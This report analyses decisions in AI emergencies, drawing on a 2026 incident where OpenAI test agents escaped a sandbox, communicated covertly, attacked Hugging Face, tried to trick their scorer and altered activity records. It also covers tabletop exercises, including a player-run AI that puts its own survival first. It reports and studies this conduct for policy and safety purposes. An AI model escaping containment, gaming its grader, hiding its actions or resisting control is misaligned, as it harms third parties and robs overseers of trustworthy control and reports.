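# Choices in an AI emergency: pausing or continuing, corporate or public duty, national advantage or global responsibility

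## What an AI emergency is and which choices it forces

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system, or someone's misuse of one, threatens severe harm and leaders must act within hours to weeks on incomplete information. The short deadline sets it apart from slower harms such as lost jobs, which a legislature can debate for years. Governments already plan for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing when the next one will come or what form it will take. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government plan for AI emergencies in the same way.

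The main concern is frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, can train them. The leading ones are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), and the best Chinese companies are some months behind. So in a crisis, a small number of executives and officials would make most of the early decisions.

### Kinds of emergency

The most familiar kind of AI emergency is misuse, in which a person or a state uses a model as a weapon. Wasil and colleagues describe two cases. In one, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) and uses them for cyberattacks. A stolen copy runs without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In the other, users get around a public model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Events in 2026 made the biological case less remote.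 According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could aid such weapons. Researchers at Stanford also used AI to create a synthetic virus, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote about it, a company tests a new model and finds that it behaves helpfully nearly all the time but is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if its good behavior were a pretense. The company has to decide whether to use the model despite this uncertainty.

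A sudden jump in capability may show up in test results before it causes any harm. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after tests over the previous few days. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. A model at the critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

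A far larger jump could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. While people still do part of that work, the months between models leave time for testing and for repairing defenses. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, predicts that full automation would remove that time, with leaps in capability that used to take three to six months coming at least every 24 hours. People who expect slower progress reject this forecast, but it explains why many researchers treat a jump in capability as an emergency in its own right. The other kinds of emergency could follow before anyone had prepared for them.

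### Who can act within days

A developer can act fastest. It can halt a training run, withdraw a model from users, restrict access to its weights and warn anyone its systems have harmed. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most serious type of alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Yet a developer may not know whether its model's good behavior will last, how close its rivals are, or what its own systems are doing at that moment.

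National governments can enforce laws but depend heavily on companies for information. The US government also lacks tools designed for AI emergencies. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or naming who should investigate one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A US bill proposed in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes risky actions its developer did not intend. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas and sue, but mainly in the months after an emergency. Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to have plans, hotlines and resident inspectors in place beforehand.

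International bodies can do the least in so short a time. They can pass on warnings and bring governments together, but none has the power to order an American or Chinese company to stop a training run. They also know only what governments and companies choose to share. New agreements take a long time to negotiate. The essay *America First* cites the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly talks among many states can go, and suggests that even a treaty between only the United States and China would have its own difficulties.

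### Three choices, and how they interlock

Leaders in such a crisis have to decide whether to stop or continue. A moratorium is a binding or agreed stop to a stated kind of AI development, and a pause is a stop meant to be temporary. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The term spread in the summer of 2026 through an open letter signed by many employees of the leading companies. Stopping limits the harm while people find out what is wrong. There are also serious reasons to continue, since the same models help scientists and help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

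A second choice is whether a developer should put its own interests or the public's first. Its leaders have obligations to investors, employees and customers, and a company that fails can no longer do safety research. But the public bears much of the risk without having agreed to it. The two interests partly overlap, because a decision that hurts the largest developers would probably also hurt many people who own no part of them. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment will account for as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave their executives a strong reason to discount bad news.

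Governments face a similar problem when they weigh national advantage against shared safety. Officials can reasonably want to keep their country's lead, measured in months of progress or in computing power, because they are responsible for their citizens' security and may not trust a rival to use the most powerful systems with restraint. But an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody controls would spread across borders.

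Each of these decisions depends on what competitors do because of racing dynamics, the pressure to be less cautious when others may get ahead. Anthropic had pledged to stop training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two players does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back.

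The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes that description. In remarks that Zvi reproduces, Irving argued that the situation had become so dangerous that nobody at a frontier developer should be advancing capabilities, and that if one company stops, it becomes easier for others to do the same. If the danger is great enough that going ahead is bad for a company even when its rivals do too, there is no dilemma, and the company is better off stopping alone. Zvi did not think the danger had reached that point, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

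A company's decision also affects its country's position. If one American developer stops while the others continue, it falls behind them, but the American lead over China may barely change. If all of them stop, the lead shrinks as fast as Chinese companies can advance on their own. *America First* suggests that this pace may be slower than it looks, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models, but it calls the argument speculation.

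### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills by running them as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on public products, but it had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world.

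The first signs came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on May 12, through a channel never intended for that purpose, and the first unauthorized internet access followed on May 26. A team at the company noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know what the earlier observations meant. They closed the gaps they had found and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were online and communicating again. The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13.

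Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that it had informed law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model was responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal network. An alarm there on July 19 started an investigation, which found the connection to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Two days later, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *White House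 monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The known damage was modest. The intruders reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The agents' conduct was more worrying. OpenAI (2026) at first described them as searching for the answers to their test. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. About 700 agents took part, and some altered records of what they had done.

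OpenAI twice had to choose between stopping and continuing. On July 5 it made repairs and continued, without the information its own staff had gathered in May. It has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After July 20 it stopped part of its work. It locked away the model mainly responsible and halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed those runs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models meant for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28,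 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but its reasons are hard to separate. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI's own policy required a pause because Astra might be rated critical. Although the episode shows that a leading developer will stop some work for a few weeks, it is weak evidence of how the company would have responded to the break-in alone.

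The law left OpenAI a great deal of discretion over its duty to the public. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official testified on August 10 that this one "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at its offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Forlini gives the period under review as July 7 to 13, and Mission Local gives it as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude May, which left it to OpenAI to establish what it had known before the attack. METR nonetheless praised the company for handing over about 1,300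 agent transcripts.

State officials then turned to slower legal measures. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2 that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, had subpoenaed the company. California sued on November 16. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" and a "warning shot," but California argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld the details. OpenAI replied that it had published extensively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found,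 as Smalley (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Anthropic and Meta did disclose incidents of their own that summer, which supports OpenAI's point about the industry but does not settle whether OpenAI was careless. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The question of the national lead arose mostly through Astra. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A week later Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that this could put the two rivals on different release schedules. A few weeks' delay at one company does little harm to the United States' lead while that lead is measured in months and another American developer keeps working. A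 long stop by all American developers would be a much harder decision.

Safety work had already crossed national borders on a small scale. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

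## Intelligence Rising: what players did in 43 simulated AI races

The Hugging Face incident is a single case, and OpenAI made most of the decisions in it alone. Researchers use tabletop exercises to learn how companies and governments might respond to one another. Participants play governments, companies or others in a simulated crisis and make decisions in turns. Intelligence Rising is one such exercise, and its makers have published a study of 43 games. Each game covers a whole race to advanced AI, so much of it moves more slowly than an emergency. In the last turns, though, players often have minutes to decide whether to release a system that could end the game for everyone.

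The idea for Intelligence Rising came from Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In 2017 Avin took part in a three-person AI role play at Oxford, which "did not end well," according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and colleagues ran free-form versions for two years, wrote fixed rules in 2019 and moved the game online in 2020. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now runs it. The charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) lists technology professionals, government AI policy teams and think tanks among its clients. In a 2026 documentary of the same name, AI entrepreneur Marc Warner brings together thinkers and leaders from the European Union, China and the United States for an AI war game, according to its festival listing, CPH:DOX's *Intelligence Rising* (2026).

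### How the game works

A game usually has four teams, often of two or three people each. Two play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, typically Alphabet (Google's parent company) or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. Each turn represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years in about four hours.

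Every team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for persuasion and lawmaking, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. Teams also have AI talent, which includes data and computing power as well as researchers. They use it to make advances on a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances require others first. The tree has two branches, one for AI that works with language and models the world, and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

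Players benefit quickly from AI progress. On a sample card in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the makers' slides for players, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to soft power. Some applications create "concerns," harms that tend to lower global stability unless players act to reduce them.

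The two technologies at the top of the technology tree would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a system that pursues goals on its own. The other is comprehensive AI services, a collection of more specialized systems that together could do the same range of work. The game's term for both is "radically transformative AI."

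Each turn starts with negotiation. Each team then commits to two actions and assigns all its talent, without knowing what the others have chosen. One action must be public, but the other can be secret, and so can research. Players may propose almost any action. A facilitator resolves all the actions at once by rolling six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. The facilitator then describes how the world has changed.

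A team can win by safely developing one of the two final technologies. It can also win by holding one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops a final technology without sufficient safety measures.

### One turn, with a choice between safety and speed

Suppose the Alphabet team is one advance away from AGI and has six units of talent, but nobody has finished an important piece of safety research. Tencent has four units and may be working on AGI in secret. In the version that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, described, a project gets one die for each unit of talent. If a single success is enough to complete a project, Alphabet's odds are easy to work out:

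| How Alphabet uses its talent | Chance of completing AGI | Chance of completing the safety research |
|---|---|---|
| All six units on AGI | 91% | 0% |
| Three units on each | 70% | 70% |
| All six units on safety | 0% | 91% |

If Alphabet splits its talent, it has only about an even chance of finishing both projects in the same turn. Tencent has an 80 percent chance of completing AGI if it commits all four units, whatever Alphabet does. If Tencent finishes first with an unsafe system, Alphabet loses too, so Alphabet cannot protect itself just by being cautious.

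Alphabet could also use one of its two actions to publicly invite Tencent and both governments to share the safety research, which would spread the cost but might reveal how close Alphabet is to AGI. It could use the other, secret action to hack Tencent and find out whether there is a race. If Tencent's players discover the hack, they will have less reason to trust the invitation.

Once a team completes a final technology, the facilitator almost always asks whether it will deploy the system now or wait. If the team deploys, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If two teams each have an 80 percent chance of a safe system, the chance that both systems are safe is only 64 percent.

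### How the researchers studied the games

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. They asked what policymakers need to know about AI's role over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' views.

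The evidence is the experience of three facilitators: Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill out a form recounting the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but this happened for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to the three questions. In a joint session, the three grouped their answers into twelve clusters of recurring patterns.

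Most of the players knew something about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The other 38 were for existing groups: seven think tanks or nonprofits, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three others.

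The study has few exact counts. It mostly uses words such as "often," and it never tallies how many games ended in war, in catastrophe or with a safe system. These are its main statements about frequency:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies they funded or supported | Most games |
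| Governments raced each other directly, often after nationalizing companies | A large minority of games |
| Companies advanced faster than governments could plan for | Most games |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| The team in second place attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
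| A state used nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final technology together | "Few" games, with frequent cheating |
| A team delayed deploying a final technology because of imminent safety concerns | No games |

### Stopping or continuing

The study's clearest result, shown in the last row, is that no team waited, even though the facilitators offered a delay in almost every game. Many of the players already worried about AI safety, and players in company roles had often spent the game telling governments how much safety mattered. Most companies put the bulk of their talent into capabilities until late in the game, then rushed to fill the gaps in safety research while they prepared to deploy.

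The result counts against the idea that knowing about the danger is enough to make people stop. Avin and colleagues had seen something similar in their early games, where nearly all players kept pursuing more advanced technology even when earlier advances had proved destabilizing and the value of the next one was unclear. Real executives might still act differently, because a player who deploys too early only loses a game, and a team that waits in the last half hour may never see how its story ends.

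Some players paused development before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these games often went better because the pause left time to check that the systems were safe. They concede that such caution is "perhaps less realistic." The benefit also comes partly from the game's rules, under which everyone loses if safety measures are insufficient. A real pause would help less than one in the game if it produced little useful safety research.

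Even a successful pause did not guarantee a good ending. In some games, all parties kept an agreement to wait until they had very high confidence in a system's safety, but the facilitator typically still rolled a die at the end to represent how uncertain global governance and technical safety remain.

### Companies against their governments

The conflict between corporate and public interests appeared mostly as a gap between what companies said and what they did. Company teams lobbied their own government and the rival country's about AI risk, then cut corners on safety in the final turns. Both helped them compete, because safety research takes talent away from the race, and a company gains if it can persuade governments to fund the research or make its competitors share the burden. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier until all the safety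 research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing it.

American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies broke commitments to theirs. Players on the Chinese side tended to act as a single team and spent most turns around the same table, even though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and never told them to cooperate. The US government usually had to offer companies something in return for their cooperation, such as favorable regulation. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources.

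Governments often tried to take control of companies near the end of a game. China could usually nationalize Tencent or Baidu, while the United States more often formed a public-private partnership. In these partnerships, the company tended to keep the final say over deployment, the most important decision, even though the government took on much of the risk and would protect the company by force if necessary.

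This pattern depends heavily on the designers' assumptions. When an American team tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator may require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Those obstacles are plausible, but running into them in the game is not evidence about American politics. The players' behavior is better evidence that, if such obstacles exist, companies keep control until very late and governments have little time left to plan a takeover.

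Governments also reacted slowly. In some games, government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or approaching AGI. The game's global stability score starts at 7 out of 10. In one example, it had fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Government players who did take strong action on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals in later turns.

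### National advantage, and the danger of second place

A lead was dangerous partly because players who were about to lose the race often believed that the winner's AI would threaten their country's survival, and felt justified in attacking before the winner could deploy it. They sometimes launched cyberattacks to steal or sabotage the system, or used military force. War never improved the final outcome. It destroyed data centers and safety research, killed or scattered skilled people, and gave the survivors a stronger reason to deploy quickly.

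Cyber power was especially destabilizing. A team could build it up in secret, whereas its rivals could usually see a military buildup and respond to it. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in AI research and the other in hacking, and in those games a theft on the final turn could erase the research lead. Cutting off a rival's chip supply worked less well. It tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and it increased mistrust.

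Through these games, the facilitators came to see an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states as critical, since a country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western countries kept their autonomy, which they considered far better than a global catastrophe. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States.

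That portrayal is weak evidence about China itself. Most players came from Europe and the United States and were noticeably less comfortable in Chinese roles. The authors also doubt that players who felt confident in a role were portraying it accurately. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

The switch mattered because the game includes a US presidential election every two turns. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation, since other countries could no longer rely on American promises. In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, Gruetzemacher said that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States," according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher added that safety can sometimes remain a priority when a government treats it as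 part of national security.

### When players cooperated

Players cooperated most easily when they started early. Avin and colleagues found that agreements were also easier to reach when players were inclined to help one another or recognized a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology close to completion. A shared threat could lead teams to forgive earlier spying and sabotage.

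The later study gives less reason to hope that governments can reach an agreement once the threat has arrived. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races often led to negotiations in the final turns, but that teams under time pressure usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did draft a hurried agreement, often at least one party broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time and signed treaties with strong verification, which let each party check that the others were complying.

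After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Under the rules, the more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat successfully. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tries anyway. Asking the question may prompt some cheating that would not have happened otherwise, but a real government or company would also know that it could cheat.

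Nationalization also helped, because a government that had taken over its companies had fewer parties to bring into an agreement and could enforce the terms at home. Players had their best chance of a safe outcome when they combined nationalization with an international agreement. But only a few games achieved both, and deception ruined some of those agreements too.

### The authors' own doubts

The facilitators designed the game, judged its outcomes, supplied the data and wrote the study. They acknowledge that this may have led them to push stories in particular directions, knowingly or not. They also exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their three accounts are not independent. They had forms for only 40 percent of the games, so much of the study relies on memory, and dramatic endings may be easier to remember.

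The players were not a random sample either, since groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth and many came from circles already interested in AI risk. They tended to be young, well educated and affluent. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. None took place in person in China, although half of the usual teams play Chinese roles.

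The rules may also make a race likely. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce partly to create tension between players. The later version rewards the first team to get far enough ahead, and it is designed so that companies outpace governments that do not regulate or plan ahead. The authors call the game implicitly zero-sum (one side's gain is another's loss), although the shared losing conditions give all teams a common interest in safety. It is therefore unsurprising that races were so common. How players behaved during a race, and which agreements held, depended more on their own decisions.

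The game includes startups only as outside shocks, even though firms such as OpenAI did much to drive real AI progress during the years of the study. The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, both to surprise players and to keep the political setting familiar. By 2024, they thought the game's pace had been more accurate than their original forecasts.

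## Other crisis exercises, and how much such exercises can show

Intelligence Rising follows a race over a decade or more. Most other AI exercises start after something has gone wrong and give players a few hours to advise a government. The organizers choose the opening crisis, the roles and sometimes the list of options, and these choices affect what the players recommend.

### The same attack with different culprits

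RAND, a US research organization, ran a scenario named Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior National Security Council officials who recommend a course of action to the president.

The scenario opens with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, the players favored very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

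| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Partner |

The deaths and damage are the same in all three cases, but the players thought the cases called for incompatible responses. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with a rogue AI. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned toward more aggressive and disruptive measures.

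In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why. A week now looks realistic for finding the culprit, since OpenAI took about that long to discover that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The same players talked through every possibility, so the result shows what they said they would do in each case. The exercise was not a controlled comparison in which RAND told one group that China had attacked and another that a rogue AI had. Officials who firmly believed that China had just killed 26 Americans might be much less willing to wait for better evidence.

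Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, shows that much also depends on what players already believe. It begins with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

All the players in a session had the same information, but they disagreed about which danger was greater. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on six sessions in *Infinite Potential*. They found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about what AGI was and whether the first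 country to build it would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

A workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025 came closer to changing only one fact. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed what several possible futures would mean for national security and what governments should do about each one, without playing roles or taking turns. In two of these futures, a single actor, American in one and Chinese in the other, controls the world's only superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

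Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report that participants' tone differed sharply between an American system and a Chinese one. When the system was American, participants debated how many of the world's problems it might solve, though they still saw serious dangers, above all a nuclear attack by a rival trying to act before it fell too far behind. When the system was Chinese, they identified no benefits, and some thought it would mean the end of the world. Several explained the difference by saying that the United States was Canada's ally.

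Participants' recommendations differed less between the two versions than their fears did. In both, they wanted other countries to pressure whoever controlled the system, through sanctions in the American version and alliances in the Chinese one. The workshop used breakout groups, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group.

Participants made the strongest case for restraint when they considered a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Their first priority was international agreements to prevent anyone from building one, and they concluded that no benefit could justify the risk. But they acknowledged that competition between countries might keep development going.

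### Acting against a company the government has backed

RAND Europe designed an exercise about a different kind of crisis with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran it once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and describe it in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played the members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

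The cabinet therefore had a stake in the company it might need to restrain. Acting against the developer meant admitting that government oversight had failed and damaging an asset the government had chosen to support. The officials had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of how dangerous it was. Because they had not agreed in advance on what would count as a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one.

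In the first turn, ministers can hope to contain the attacks by making FlowGPT's developer restrict access. In the second, a competitor's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, offers the same capabilities with few safeguards. Criminals can switch to it, so restricting FlowGPT still hurts the national company but protects far fewer people. Players who met the open-weight model first might never consider the restriction worth the harm to the company, but all three exercises presented the turns in the same order, so they cannot show whether this is true.

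These exercises were more official than most because they involved senior officials and a government institute. On October 16, 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies also intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks as financial services become more digital and interconnected. The governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

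Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also privately rehearsed for a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Much of the planning concerns how to educate members of Congress so that the companies can influence the policies leaders would turn to afterward. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

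A company has good reason to prepare for angry legislators, and Congress may well need its expertise. But an exercise about managing a backlash is unlikely to show whether the company should have stopped its work before the catastrophe.

### Giving the AI a player

In the RAND scenarios, the organizers decide in advance what the AI does. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a person plays the AI. The exercise starts from the same assumption as the group's forecast, *AI 2027*, that AI systems will improve themselves and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Players then try to reach a better ending.

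In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable and better at training its successors.

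A dice roll decided the AI's values at the start. The organizers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

An AI played by a person is less predictable than a scripted one. The rogue AI in Robot Insurgency never communicates, and the players could only guess at its goals. In the AI Futures exercise, the AI can respond to what the other players do. But as Adler points out, no human player can think of everything a superintelligence could. If the humans win, they have therefore only beaten a weaker opponent. A win for the AI is more informative because the player achieved it without superhuman planning, although the facilitator still decided which of the player's plans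 would work.

Two other versions of the game involved similar danger and differed mainly in which government wanted to pause. In one, a capable US president who took the danger seriously led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China took the danger seriously and sought a pause, while the American side behaved as players expected it to in reality. China had less computing power and international influence, so it had little to offer the US, which was ahead and did not want to stop, and the AIs won easily. Each version was played only once, and a bolder Chinese team might have obtained a deal.

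### What players could not easily choose

In most of these exercises, players would have had to raise the idea of stopping AI development themselves. In Robot Insurgency, players had to decide how to respond to an attack and prevent another, and they mostly discussed shutting down vehicles, robots and other vulnerable machines. In Two Moonshots, they faced a Chinese crash program and a company that wanted help. To help the company, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules. Some also saw a chance to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

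These exercises therefore don't show that officials would reject a pause. Intelligence Rising is better evidence on that point because its facilitators regularly offered a delay. In Ottawa, participants could discuss policies well ahead of any crisis, and the resulting report included an international agreement with the power to enforce a moratorium on superintelligence.

How much players know about the rival's intentions also makes a large difference. In Two Moonshots, American intelligence has established that China is racing, so players can doubt only whether China will meet its deadline. In Robot Insurgency, they do not know whether China is an enemy or another victim. Real leaders are likely to be closer to the second situation, at least at first, and an exercise that removes this uncertainty makes it easier to justify going faster.

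Time limits also favor some choices over others. In Adler's session, the AI grew stronger every half hour, so players who waited for better information would face a more capable opponent. Participants in Ottawa had a full day and received a background paper in advance, and they recommended slower measures such as treaties, research on control and new institutions. But they also had no emergency to deal with, so the extra time is only one possible reason for the difference.

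None of the accounts mentions a player who spoke for the general public. Players in two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions did bring up the public, at first because they wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their plans, and later to ask how people might try to protect themselves against the AI. These are reasonable concerns for a security official, but we cannot learn from them what risks the public would accept or whether it would want development to stop. A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and debate before they vote, would be a better way to find out.

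### What the exercises can establish

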